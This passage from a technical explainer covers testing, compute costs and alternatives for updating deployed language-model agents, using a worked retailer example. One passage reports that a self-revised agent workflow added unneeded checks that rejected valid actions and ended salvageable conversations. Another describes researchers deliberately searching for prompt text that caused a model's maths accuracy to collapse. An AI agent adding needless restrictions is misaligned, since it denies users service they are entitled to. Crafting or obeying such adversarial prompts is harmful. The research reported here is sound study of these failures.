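2. **Test the model every few steps on the same 500 held-out items from the new task, and save each checkpoint tested.** If about a tenth of the results change between two checkpoints, 500 items are enough to detect a fall of 4 points. The average reward during training is a poor substitute because the problems keep changing.
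3. **Stop when the score is at least 4 points below its best in two tests in a row.** One low score may be chance, especially after many tests. The developer should also stop if the score has stopped rising, since further training can only add to the forgetting.
4. **Choose the checkpoint with the best score, then test it on new items.** The highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so the developer needs a second measurement.
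5. **Compare that checkpoint with the version in use on the new task, and with both permanent checkpoints on old tasks.** Comparison with the version in use prevents a good update from giving way to a worse one, and comparison with the original release catches slow losses.
6. **If it fails, discard the whole round.** The next round starts from the last version that passed, and any KL penalty uses that version or the original release as its reference.

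Suppose the retailer's model starts at 60% on parcel complaints, then scores 68%, 71%, 66% and 65% in successive tests. Training stops because the last two scores are both more than 4 points below the best, and the developer takes the checkpoint that scored 71%. That checkpoint scores 69% on new items, still a clear improvement. But if it is 5 points worse at warranty claims than the original release, the developer discards it and repeats the round with more replay or fewer steps.

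Starting each round from the last accepted version lets improvements accumulate, along with small undetected losses. The alternative is to retrain the original release on the combined data from all accepted rounds. STaR, the 2022 self-training method that Yu and colleagues adapted, restarted from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting. A restart also removes any loss of plasticity, and mixing the tasks stops the latest one from overwriting the others.

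Restarting from the original release takes more training each round, because the model has to retrain on all the data collected so far. If each week's data takes one hour of training, building on the last version takes 50 hours over 50 weeks, while restarting every week takes 1 + 2 + … + 50, or 1,275 hours. Restarting every tenth week takes 195 hours: 45 for the ordinary weeks and 150 for the five restarts. The developer could also restart only for a specific reason, such as two failed rounds in a row or a new task that the original release learns clearly better than the current version.

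## What a weight update costs in compute

Over 50 weeks, restarting from the original release every week takes about 25 times as much training as building on the last version. Whether a developer can afford that depends on what one round of training costs. Most of the cost is for time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run and train language models, which developers measure in GPU-hours. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) assumes that an A100, an older GPU, costs $2 per hour, close to the median rental price in 2026. Newer GPUs usually cost more.

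An RL update uses compute to generate attempts, run tools and simulated customers, score the attempts, train the model, and run a reference model if training includes a KL penalty. The developer also needs resources for failed runs, regression tests, and storing and serving the new weights. SFT on existing examples doesn't require new attempts, but the developer still has to test and serve the updated model.

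### Counting operations

To process one token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total. A forward pass, which calculates the probabilities for the next token, therefore takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights in use. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each layer's inputs (about 2N operations) and on each weight (about 2N more), so training takes about 6N operations per token in total.

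N includes only the active weights, which are those used to process a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token.

Dividing the number of operations by the GPU's actual speed gives the time they take. This works well for ordinary training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used operation counts to estimate that the original training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.5 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The paper's cost estimate was about half the reported $5.6 million, mainly because it assumed a lower price per operation.

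### A worked example

Suppose the retailer's agent has 8 billion weights and the developer trains it with GRPO for 200 steps. Each step uses 64 complaints, with 16 attempts at each and 8,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 204,800 attempts and 1.64 billion tokens. The GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, but reaches only 5% of this when generating text and 40% in the other passes. For each item,

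GPU-seconds = tokens × operations per token / (peak speed × share of peak reached)

| Item | Operations per token | Share of peak | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the attempts | 2N | 5% | 145.6 |
| Training on them | 6N | 40% | 54.6 |
| Reference model for the KL penalty | 2N | 40% | 18.2 |
| **Total** | | | **about 218** |

At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $440. The developer would need at least 44 GPUs to finish within Cursor's five-hour release cycle.

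SFT on 40 million tokens takes about 1.3 GPU-hours, which costs less than $3. The RL run uses about 164 times as much compute because it processes 41 times as many tokens and each token takes four times as much compute. The SFT figure excludes generating the examples, which would add about 7 GPU-hours if the agent had to do it and half its attempts succeeded.

The RL estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

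| Change | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens per attempt | 55 |
| 32,000 tokens per attempt | 874 |
| 8 attempts per complaint | 109 |
| 32 attempts per complaint | 437 |
| Generation at 2.5% of peak speed | 364 |
| Generation at 10% of peak speed | 146 |

The figure for 32,000 tokens is too low because the 2N rule leaves out attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For a typical model of this size, attention adds about 15% to the operations in an 8,000-token attempt and about 59% in a 32,000-token attempt.

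The example also leaves out the text the agent reads, such as database results, and the machines that run its tools. Scoring takes almost no compute if a program can check that the refund went through. Having another 8-billion-weight model read and judge every attempt adds about 18 GPU-hours. SEAL's scoring takes far more compute because each score requires a separate round of training.

Calls to commercial models can also be a large part of the bill. In the virtual-cell project, a month of work by AI agents cost $4,040 in GPU time and $3,339 in calls to DeepSeek models. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used about 20,000 calls to two commercial models to build the training data for its image experiments.

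### Why long agent tasks leave GPUs idle

The 5% figure for generation is low because generating text leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. To produce one token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a GPU that reads 3.35 terabytes per second needs about 5 milliseconds to read it. The arithmetic for that token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so a GPU working on a single attempt would reach about 0.3% of its peak speed.

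Working on many attempts at once helps because the GPU can read the weights once for all of them. But it also has to read each attempt's stored intermediate results, which grow with the attempt's length. With 50 attempts in progress, each 4,000 tokens long, a typical model of this size would reach about 6% of the GPU's peak speed. Training is more efficient because all the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them together.

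Agents add other delays. An attempt pauses whenever the agent waits for a database or a simulated customer, and the GPU sits idle unless it has other attempts to work on. Attempts also vary in length. If 1,000 of the 1,024 attempts in a step finish within two minutes and the other 24 take ten, most of the hardware is mostly idle for eight minutes, unless training can start without the slow ones.

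In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the compute used to train agents in four simulated environments. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes for 100 steps with GRPO and with ten self-distillation methods, using eight H800 GPUs for each run. The table shows the GPU-hours for GRPO, excluding time spent on testing and saving.

| Environment | Maximum actions | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 9 billion |
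|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 50 | 108 | 120 | 177 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 20 | 40 | 69 | 89 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 15 | 31 | 43 | 65 |
| Search-QA (questions with a search tool) | 4 | 16 | 32 | 47 |

At every model size, runs took longer in environments that allowed more actions. The largest model has 4.5 times as many weights as the smallest, but its runs took only 1.6 to 3 times as long. If arithmetic took up most of the run time, the increase would have been closer to 4.5 times. Waiting time that does not depend on model size probably explains part of the gap, though the models' attempts also varied in length.

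Training can shorten an agent's attempts. Xi and colleagues found that a 3-billion-weight agent in the BabyAI grid world averaged 10.8 turns and 625 tokens per task before training, and 4.2 turns and 161 tokens after training on the easier tasks. Attempts get longer when the agent fails. In one of Zhong and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the agent ended up failing almost every task while using nearly all 50 allowed actions. That run took 193 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for a GRPO run that reached 82% success with the same model.

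Idle GPUs still cost money if the developer rents them by the hour. In the virtual-cell project, an average of only three of the eight GPUs were in use during the final days, according to activity logs. The project's $4,040 covers only the time the GPUs were in use. Renting all eight throughout would have cost about $11,000.

### Comparing the estimate with real runs

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, using eight H100 GPUs, whose peak speed is close to the speed assumed in the example. Each step used 256 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens and no reference model. For attempts of 8,000 tokens, the formula gives about 113 seconds per step. The steps took about 60 seconds on a fact-checking task and 163 seconds on predicting the output of code. The formula gives less than 163 seconds even if every attempt reached the length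 limit, so the example's hardware assumptions are too generous for some runs.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that 1,000 steps with another 8-billion-weight model took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Each step used 768 attempts at mathematics problems, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. That is about 7 GPU-seconds per attempt, compared with 3.8 in the worked example, even though their GB200 GPUs are faster. They assigned 64 GPUs to generation and 16 to training, so generation took an even larger share of the hardware than in the example.

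*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an older and much larger case. Training R1-Zero, which learned by RL alone, took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. With another 5,000 GPU-hours to create the SFT data, the total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Thinking Machines count 5.3 million attempts in the R1-Zero run, which gives about 69 GPU-seconds per attempt. This is more than in the example partly because the model has 4.6 times as many active weights. The rest of the difference probably comes from longer attempts and less efficient use of the hardware.

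Several agent-training reports from 2026 also give GPU-hours. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) covers household tasks and reasoning with code. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) compares SFT with test-time RL, which trains the model on tasks as it encounters them.

| Report | Task | GPU | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* | Websites (WebArena-Lite) | H20 | 29.8 | 38.0 |
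| *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* | ALFWorld | H20 | 12.2 | 54.0 |
| *The Cost of Failure* | ALFWorld | A800 | – | 180 |
| *The Cost of Failure* | Reasoning with code | A800 | – | 200 |
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | Agent with 8 billion weights | H200 | – | 288 |

The example's 218 GPU-hours is within the range of these RL runs, but the GPUs differ in speed. An A800 has about a third of the example GPU's peak speed, and an H20 about a seventh. At $2 per GPU-hour, each run costs between $76 and $576. RL cost only 1.3 times as much as SFT on the website tasks and 4.4 times as much on ALFWorld, so the 164-fold gap in the worked example does not hold generally. The size of the gap depends mostly on how much data each method uses.

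### How little one reward teaches

RL needs so many attempts partly because a reward for success or failure carries at most one bit of information. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the limit is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A success-or-failure reward carries an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds a tenth of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Thinking Machines show that this limits the information about the reward that an ordinary RL update can gain from one attempt, whatever the size of the model. The example's 204,800 attempts therefore provide at most 204,800 bits, or about 940 per GPU-hour.

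The company estimates that text datasets usually contain about 1 bit per token, so 40 million tokens of SFT data hold about 40 million bits. This figure exaggerates the advantage of SFT, since most of those bits describe the exact wording of the examples, while the reward's single bit records whether the agent solved the problem. But an attempt of 80,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much compute as one of 8,000 and still provides only one bit.

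GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. At a 10% success rate, 19% of groups of 16 fail completely. Groups of eight take half as much compute to generate, but 43% of them fail completely. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 fail completely, so most of the generation is wasted.

An agent learns more from the same compute when it trains on complaints that it sometimes resolves. Khatri and colleagues stopped using problems once the model had solved them in at least 90% of its attempts, which raised the model's projected final accuracy. Checking intermediate steps also helps. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that using rewards with at least three such checks helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. The retailer could check whether the agent found the right order and read the right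 policy before it offered a refund. Distillation provides a signal at every token, which helps explain why it needs less compute when a good teacher exists.

He and colleagues also compared using compute for more attempts per task, more tasks or more environments. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. In their main experiment, on mathematics and code with an 8-billion-weight model, doubling the attempts per task removed about 7% of the loss that adding attempts could remove. The corresponding figures were 16% for doubling the tasks and 25% for doubling the environments. Doubling the attempts per task also doubled the number of tokens used, while doubling the tasks or environments left it almost unchanged.

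For the retailer, this suggests adding new kinds of complaint or different order systems before raising the group size from 16 to 32 attempts. He and colleagues found that extra tasks helped very little when there were only a few environments. New environments take work to build, but extra attempts still ranked last when the researchers accounted for that work.

### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance improves with RL compute. They describe the improvement with the curve

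share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B measures how steeply performance rises. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, B was about 1.7. At that value, a run reaches 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 76% at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times. The doubling from four to eight times C_mid uses as much compute as the whole run before it and adds only 6 percentage points.

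A curve fitted to the first half of the run accurately predicted the second half. The developer can use the same method to estimate whether a longer run is worthwhile, although the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics problems and some programming. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when performance rose quickly and almost in a straight line. The retailer's 218-hour update might stay within this early phase, but performance on a narrow task such as parcel complaints could reach its limit sooner.

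More compute can't make up for a poor setup. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised one setup's predicted performance limit from 52% to 61%, though it made little difference in their final method. Training with longer attempts, of up to 32,000 tokens, improved the model more slowly at first but eventually gave better results. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the RL compute used on the smaller model. If the retailer can afford to serve a more capable model, starting with one may therefore be cheaper than training a weaker model for longer.

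### Lowering the bill

LoRA reduces training compute from 6N to slightly more than 4N operations per token, because it doesn't calculate gradients for the original weights. For an n by n matrix and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines count 3n² multiplications for full training and 2n² + 6nr for LoRA. With n = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full training.

LoRA reduces the compute for the SFT update by a third, from 1.3 to 0.9 GPU-hours. It reduces the RL update by only 8%, from 218 to 200 GPU-hours, because it does not speed up generation. In later tests of short RL runs on models with 1 to 3 billion weights, LoRA preserved accuracy without a KL penalty. Without that penalty, the reference model could also be left out, which would reduce the RL update to 182 GPU-hours.

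LoRA's memory saving matters more than its lower operation count. Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for this model, which is too much for an 80-gigabyte GPU. LoRA needs little more than the 16 gigabytes of original weights plus working space. Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full training. A developer who already knows a good rate for full training can use this rule to choose one for LoRA. Avoiding even one trial RL run this way saves more GPU-hours than LoRA's lower operation count does.

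Asynchronous training reduces idle time by running generation and training at the same time. In PipelineRL, the version that Khatri and colleagues preferred, some GPUs generate attempts continuously while others train. After each update, the training GPUs send the new weights to the others, which use them to finish the attempts already in progress. PipelineRL reached about the same final performance with less compute than a method that alternates between generation and training. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a similar split for agents with many turns, in which a separate service runs the attempts.

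The drawback is that some of the training data is slightly off-policy. Khatri and colleagues got good results when training ran up to eight updates ahead of generation, with a correction for the difference between model versions, but they did not measure forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, generating new answers once per pass through the data was enough to prevent most forgetting. A lag of eight small updates is therefore probably safe, but the developer should still test for lost abilities.

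Reusing attempts reduces how many the model has to generate. If the developer halved the number of attempts in the worked example and trained on each one twice, compute would fall from 218 to about 137 GPU-hours. This helps only if the second pass teaches the model nearly as much as new attempts would. Tiwari and colleagues tested reuse in a method that alternates between improving prompts and training weights. They reused attempts from the prompt stage that were suitable for training and at most six updates old. These supplied 22% of the training attempts and cut the average step from 66 to 47 seconds, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

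Methods that learn more in each step do not always save compute. Zhong and colleagues compared self-distillation methods with GRPO 120 times. Self-distillation took longer in 112 of the comparisons, and in 58 of those it also ended with a lower score. On ALFWorld, the AgentOPSD method averaged 68% success after 100 steps, compared with 58% for GRPO. But with the same training time as GRPO, AgentOPSD reached only 38%. Developers should therefore compare methods at equal compute as well as after equal numbers of steps.

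### The cost of protection, testing and failed runs

Most ways of protecting old abilities take little compute compared with generating attempts. In the worked example, adding 1% of stored text takes about half a GPU-hour, and the reference model for a KL penalty adds 18 GPU-hours, or 9%. Replay takes more compute when the agent has to attempt old tasks again. If old tasks make up 20% of each batch and the number of new-task attempts stays the same, the whole run takes a quarter more compute, or about 55 more GPU-hours.

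Using extra compute to prevent forgetting may not help. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on three tasks in turn and tried both 20% replay and a weak KL penalty. Plain RL had already kept its skill at the first task, so neither addition improved retention. Neither helped with the second task, which plain RL had trouble learning. The model scored 20.4% on that task with plain RL, 19.1% with replay and 20.2% with the penalty. A developer should first measure how much the agent forgets without protection, then decide how much compute to use on preventing it.

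Testing takes more compute. Checking ten old abilities for a 2-point fall takes about 33,000 attempts. At 8,000 tokens each, these use 23 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute for the RL run but 18 times that for the SFT run. Testing 500 new-task items every five steps during RL adds another 14 GPU-hours. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, testing every five steps and saving checkpoints took 13% of the total compute.

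Failed runs also use compute. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, 16 of 132 runs ended with a score below 5 out of 100, including nine in which a 2-billion-weight model never learned the ScienceWorld tasks. If one run in eight fails and the developer finds out only at the end, the average compute per successful run rises by a seventh. Testing during training can reduce this waste by letting the developer stop a failing run early.

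| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Generation, training and reference model | 218 |
| Tests during training | 14 |
| Final regression tests | 23 |
| Allowance for failed runs | 33 |
| **Total for one RL update** | **about 290** |

This comes to about $580, not counting tools, staff or experiments to find good settings. If the hardware and settings have not changed, the final tests can reuse saved results for the older checkpoints and run only the new model.

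Serving the agent may use more compute than updating it. If the retailer handles 100,000 conversations a day at 8,000 tokens each, generation takes about 71 GPU-hours per day. The whole update uses about as much compute as four days of service. An update that shortened the average conversation by a quarter would save about 18 GPU-hours a day, so it would save as much compute as it used in just over two weeks.

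### One update for everyone or one per user

The retailer could train one set of weights for all its customers or a separate set for each. Separate RL updates are not feasible at this scale. Repeating the 218-hour run for 1,000 users would take 218,000 GPU-hours and cost about $437,000. Each user also generates too little real experience to learn from. A user who has 20 conversations a month provides at most 20 bits of reward in that time, while the shared update uses 204,800 attempts.

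SFT appears to need less compute, but testing the updated weights can take far more than training them. If the developer divides the 40 million tokens among 1,000 users, each user's update takes about 5 GPU-seconds, and all the updates together still take 1.3 GPU-hours. But each new set of weights can fail in its own way. A test of only 500 attempts per user would take about 356 GPU-hours in total, 267 times as much as the training. The full set of regression tests would take more than 23,000 GPU-hours.

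Adapters are easier to store and serve than full copies of the model. A full copy takes 16 gigabytes, so separate copies for 1,000 users would take 16 terabytes, and an 80-gigabyte GPU could hold only a few at once. Based on Thinking Machines' adapter sizes for Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-8 adapter has about 22 million weights and takes 44 megabytes, so 1,000 adapters take 44 gigabytes. One server can keep many adapters in memory beside a single copy of the original model and answer requests for different users at the same time.

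This works only while the adapters stay separate, because merging one into the original weights produces another full model to store and serve. The cheapest arrangement for the retailer is one thoroughly tested update for everyone. Separate adapters make more sense for a company that sells the agent to a few dozen retailers. Each retailer has its own policies and enough conversations to train on, and can spread the cost of testing over thousands of customers.

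## Storing lessons in memory and prompts instead of weights

An agent that keeps its lessons as text needs no training run, and its notes don't change the model's weights. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to avoid both the compute needed for retraining and catastrophic forgetting. It does save training compute, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, so a bad note can make it fail at a task it used to do well. The agent also has to reread its notes each time it uses them, which takes compute.

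### Looking up past cases

Memento divides the agent into a planner, which breaks a task into steps, and an executor, which carries them out with tools such as web search. After each task, the software saves a case consisting of the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. When a new task arrives, a small network turns its text into a list of numbers. The software finds the four saved cases whose tasks have the most similar numbers and adds them to the planner's prompt. Failed cases also help the planner by showing it which plans to avoid.

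A second version ranks cases by how useful they are likely to be. It trains a two-layer network to predict whether the planner will succeed after seeing a given case. This network has far fewer weights than a language model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of questions that the agent could research on the web, and scored the answers by F1 (overlap with the correct answer).

| System | Language models | Average F1 |
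|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, a trained agent | Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8% |
| Memento without stored cases | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 59.9% |
| Memento with stored cases | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 66.6% |

Memento beat the trained agent by 14.8 points, but it was already 8.1 points ahead before it stored anything, because it used much stronger models and a planner. The comparison therefore can't show that memory works better than training. Memory added an estimated 6.7 points. In a separate test of how many cases to retrieve, the gain peaked at 4.6 points with four cases, and retrieving more, up to 32, didn't help further.

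The evidence for steady improvement over time is weaker. Over five rounds on the same questions, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the better version of the memory. It rose slightly more without any stored cases, from 78.7% to 84.5%, so something other than memory caused most of the improvement, and the advantage from memory shrank from 1.8 points to about 1. Zhou and colleagues explain that the memory soon filled up with cases from the roughly 3,000 available tasks, which left few new cases to add.

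Stored cases did help with unfamiliar questions. Cases from four of the datasets raised scores on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

Memento uses no compute to train its language models, but they process many input tokens per task. On GAIA, a test of tool use, a sample of the easiest tasks averaged 26,000 input tokens and 4,700 output tokens, and the hardest averaged 121,000 and 9,800. Most of the increase came from tool results and intermediate steps.

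### Rewriting the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve the agent's standing instructions instead of looking up individual cases. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a few tasks and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any written feedback, such as an error message.
2. Give these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
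3. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If it scores higher, test it on a larger validation set and add it to a pool.
4. Choose another prompt from the pool and repeat. Only prompts that are among the best on at least one validation task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks are more likely to come up.
5. When the budget runs out, keep the prompt with the best average score.

The fourth step keeps a prompt that handles one unusual kind of complaint well, even if its average score is mediocre, so that later versions can build on it. In a test on four tasks, always rewriting the prompt with the best average score gave half as much improvement.

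This method's comparison with RL is fairer than Memento's because the method and the RL baseline both used Qwen3-8B. The baseline used GRPO to train a LoRA adapter with 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| Following instructions | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
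| Finding evidence for claims | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks with about a sixth as many attempts on average. The headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from the instruction-following task and includes only the 678 attempts made before the search found its best prompt.

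The GRPO runs improved the average by only 3.7 points and made one task slightly worse, but 24,000 attempts is less than an eighth of the number in the retailer's RL update. The results show that rewriting a prompt improves an agent more than RL does over a few thousand attempts, but RL can overtake it with longer training. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, an optimised prompt raised accuracy on a harder evidence-finding task from 2.6% to 10.1%, while RL raised it to 19.7%. On predicting the output of code, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 30.2% with the prompt and to 41.4% with RL.

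At the retailer's 8,000 tokens per attempt, a typical GEPA search of 3,936 attempts would take about 2.8 GPU-hours, plus the calls to the model that rewrites the prompt, compared with 218 GPU-hours for the RL run. Most of this saving comes from needing fewer attempts. With the same number of attempts, leaving out the training and the reference model would save only a third of the GPU-hours.

Prompts can also work on models other than the one they were optimised for. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9.0 points. A retailer that replaces its model can therefore keep its prompts, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

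### Turning a group of attempts into a written lesson

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the group comparison from GRPO but replaces the numerical advantage with text. The model makes several attempts at the same task, with its current list of lessons in the prompt. It then compares the attempts, writes down what distinguished the better ones, and updates the list for the next group of attempts.

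In the earlier GRPO example, two of the retailer's four attempts at a parcel complaint succeeded. The text version might produce the lesson "Check the tracking record before offering a refund". A written lesson can hold far more information than one reward per attempt, but it can also be wrong, since the model has to infer which difference mattered. If the two successful attempts also began with an apology, the model might attribute their success to that instead.

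The method saves the compute used for training, but it still has to generate every group of attempts. It also needs extra model calls to compare the attempts, and reading the lessons later takes additional compute.

### Forgetting with fixed weights

Yu and colleagues, whose experiment on retraining small models with elastic weight consolidation was described earlier, also tested three kinds of agent whose weights never changed. The clearest result came from a test of memory, in which GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini built up a file of strategy notes from probability, basic algebra and number theory problems, then updated it while working on geometry. Average accuracy on the three old subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. New notes had replaced some of the old ones and drew the models' attention away from others.

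Yu and colleagues then repeated the geometry stage with a rule that protected notes that had proved helpful. Accuracy on the old subjects was 83.3%, so the rule prevented most of the loss. The averages cover 1,200 answers, 200 per subject for each model. Reliably detecting a 2.3-point fall would take about 1,500 answers if a tenth of them changed, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

The second experiment used a bank of at most 30 written skills. The agent learned algebra, geometry and number theory in turn. When the bank was full, the software deleted the least-used skills, so number theory skills replaced geometry skills. A protected version merged similar skills to make room and kept the most useful old ones. With GPT-5 nano, it finished with 85.9% in algebra, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary version. It also scored 2.4 points higher in number theory, which the agent learned last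 and had no time to forget. Some of the benefit therefore came from having a better set of skills, as well as from forgetting less.

In the third experiment, a language model rewrote the agent's workflow, meaning its prompts and the order of its steps. The tasks were simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agent began with a workflow built for simple tasks, and the language model revised it using failures on complex ones. The revisions were unrestricted in one branch, while in the other they had to respect the original workflow's main goals, output rules and precautions. The table shows average success with GPT-5.1 after the revisions.

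| Tasks | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |

The unrestricted workflow had accumulated extra checks. These sometimes helped with long tasks, but they also rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual and ended conversations the agent could have saved. A retailer could easily make the same mistake by adding a check after every complaint.

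The 11-point difference on simple tasks compares two revised workflows, so it doesn't measure how much either had lost since the start. It also comes from only 68 tasks. The protected workflow solved 35 of them and the other solved 27. The protected workflow also did better with GPT-5 nano, solving 36 to the other's 31, but a single rewrite that happened to go well could account for much of the gap.

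Even harmless-looking text in a prompt can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed their method to search for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. The instructions they found added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the normal ones. The model's mathematical knowledge was intact, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Ordinary notes will rarely be this harmful, since the researchers were deliberately searching for failures.

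### Testing a lesson before storing it

A lesson can work on the task that produced it and fail on others. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons on the original task, similar tasks, tasks that only looked similar, and old tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did the most harm. For instance, "Refund late parcels" would be a poor rule for a customer who had asked for a later delivery date.

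Their solution requires the agent to write each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check it. The software adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of tasks. It stores the lesson only if

- the average gain on tasks it should help is large enough,
- the failure rate on tasks designed to mislead it is low enough, and
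- the average loss on old tasks is small enough.

If a lesson helps but its failures have something in common, the agent gets one chance to narrow the lesson's condition. The refund lesson might become "Refund parcels that are late through the carrier's fault". The software then tests the revised lesson again. It also monitors stored lessons in use and stops retrieving those that repeatedly cause problems.

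With this gate, the agent completed 72.4% of simulated retail service tasks and 48.7% of airline ones. Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the lessons it stored were harmful, a lower share than with the methods they compared it with.

The gate uses compute for every lesson, including those it rejects. With 20 tasks in each set, each lesson needs 120 attempts, or about 0.09 GPU-hours for the retailer. Testing 100 lessons takes about 8.5 GPU-hours, three times as much as the GEPA search but little compared with an RL run. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out rare failures. A lesson that fails once in 20 misleading tasks could have a true failure rate above 20%. Tang and colleagues' theoretical analysis allows for this by using cautious confidence limits instead of the observed averages. In practice, this means testing more tasks or rejecting more lessons.

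### When retraining becomes cheaper

A lesson in the prompt uses compute every time the model reads it. Over a million calls, a 2,000-token lesson adds two billion input tokens. Processing them with the retailer's 8-billion-weight model takes about 22 GPU-hours, or $44, at 40% of the GPU's peak speed. If each of the retailer's 100,000 daily conversations involves ten calls, the agent makes a million calls a day, and the lesson adds nearly a third to the 71 GPU-hours it spends generating text each day.

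Caching can avoid much of this computation. When many calls begin with the same text, the serving software can reuse its intermediate results for that text. This works well for a fixed prompt at the start of every call, but less well for Memento's cases, which change from task to task. The cached results still take up GPU memory, and the model still has to compare each new token with them.

To find the point at which retraining becomes cheaper, divide the extra compute for the weight update by the compute that the shorter prompt saves on each call:

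break-even calls = (compute for the update − compute for finding the lesson) / compute for reading the lesson once

Updating the weights and adding the lesson to the prompt require the same final regression tests, so this comparison leaves them out. The retailer's RL update takes about 265 GPU-hours, including tests during training and an allowance for failed runs. SFT on the agent's own successes takes about 8 GPU-hours, and finding the lesson with GEPA takes 2.8.

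| Weight update | Cost of reading 2,000 tokens | Break-even calls |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.08 GPU-seconds, no caching | 11.8 million |
| RL | 0.008 GPU-seconds, if caching saves 90% | 118 million |
| RL | $0.002, if the developer pays $1 per million input tokens | 260,000 |
| SFT | 0.08 GPU-seconds, no caching | 250,000 |

At a million calls a day, the RL update would pay for itself in about 12 days without caching and in about four months with it. A retailer that repeated the RL update every week would never recover the cost from shorter prompts alone. SFT would pay for itself in six hours if it taught the agent the same thing without damaging anything else. The figures in the third row apply only if the provider charges the same price for the retrained model as for the original, which a developer would need to check.

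The calculation assumes the two agents are equally good. If the agent trained with RL also resolves more complaints, that may matter far more than the difference in tokens. A lesson retrieved in only one call out of a hundred adds, on average, a hundredth as many tokens per call as one included every time, so its break-even point is a hundred times further away.

### Improving prompts and weights together

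Tiwari and colleagues combined the two approaches in Fast-Slow Training, where the prompts are the fast part and the weights are the slow part. Every six RL steps, GEPA uses the current model to revise a set of four or eight prompts. The model then makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts. The software calculates advantages across all eight attempts, so an attempt can earn a positive advantage through a better prompt as well as better reasoning.

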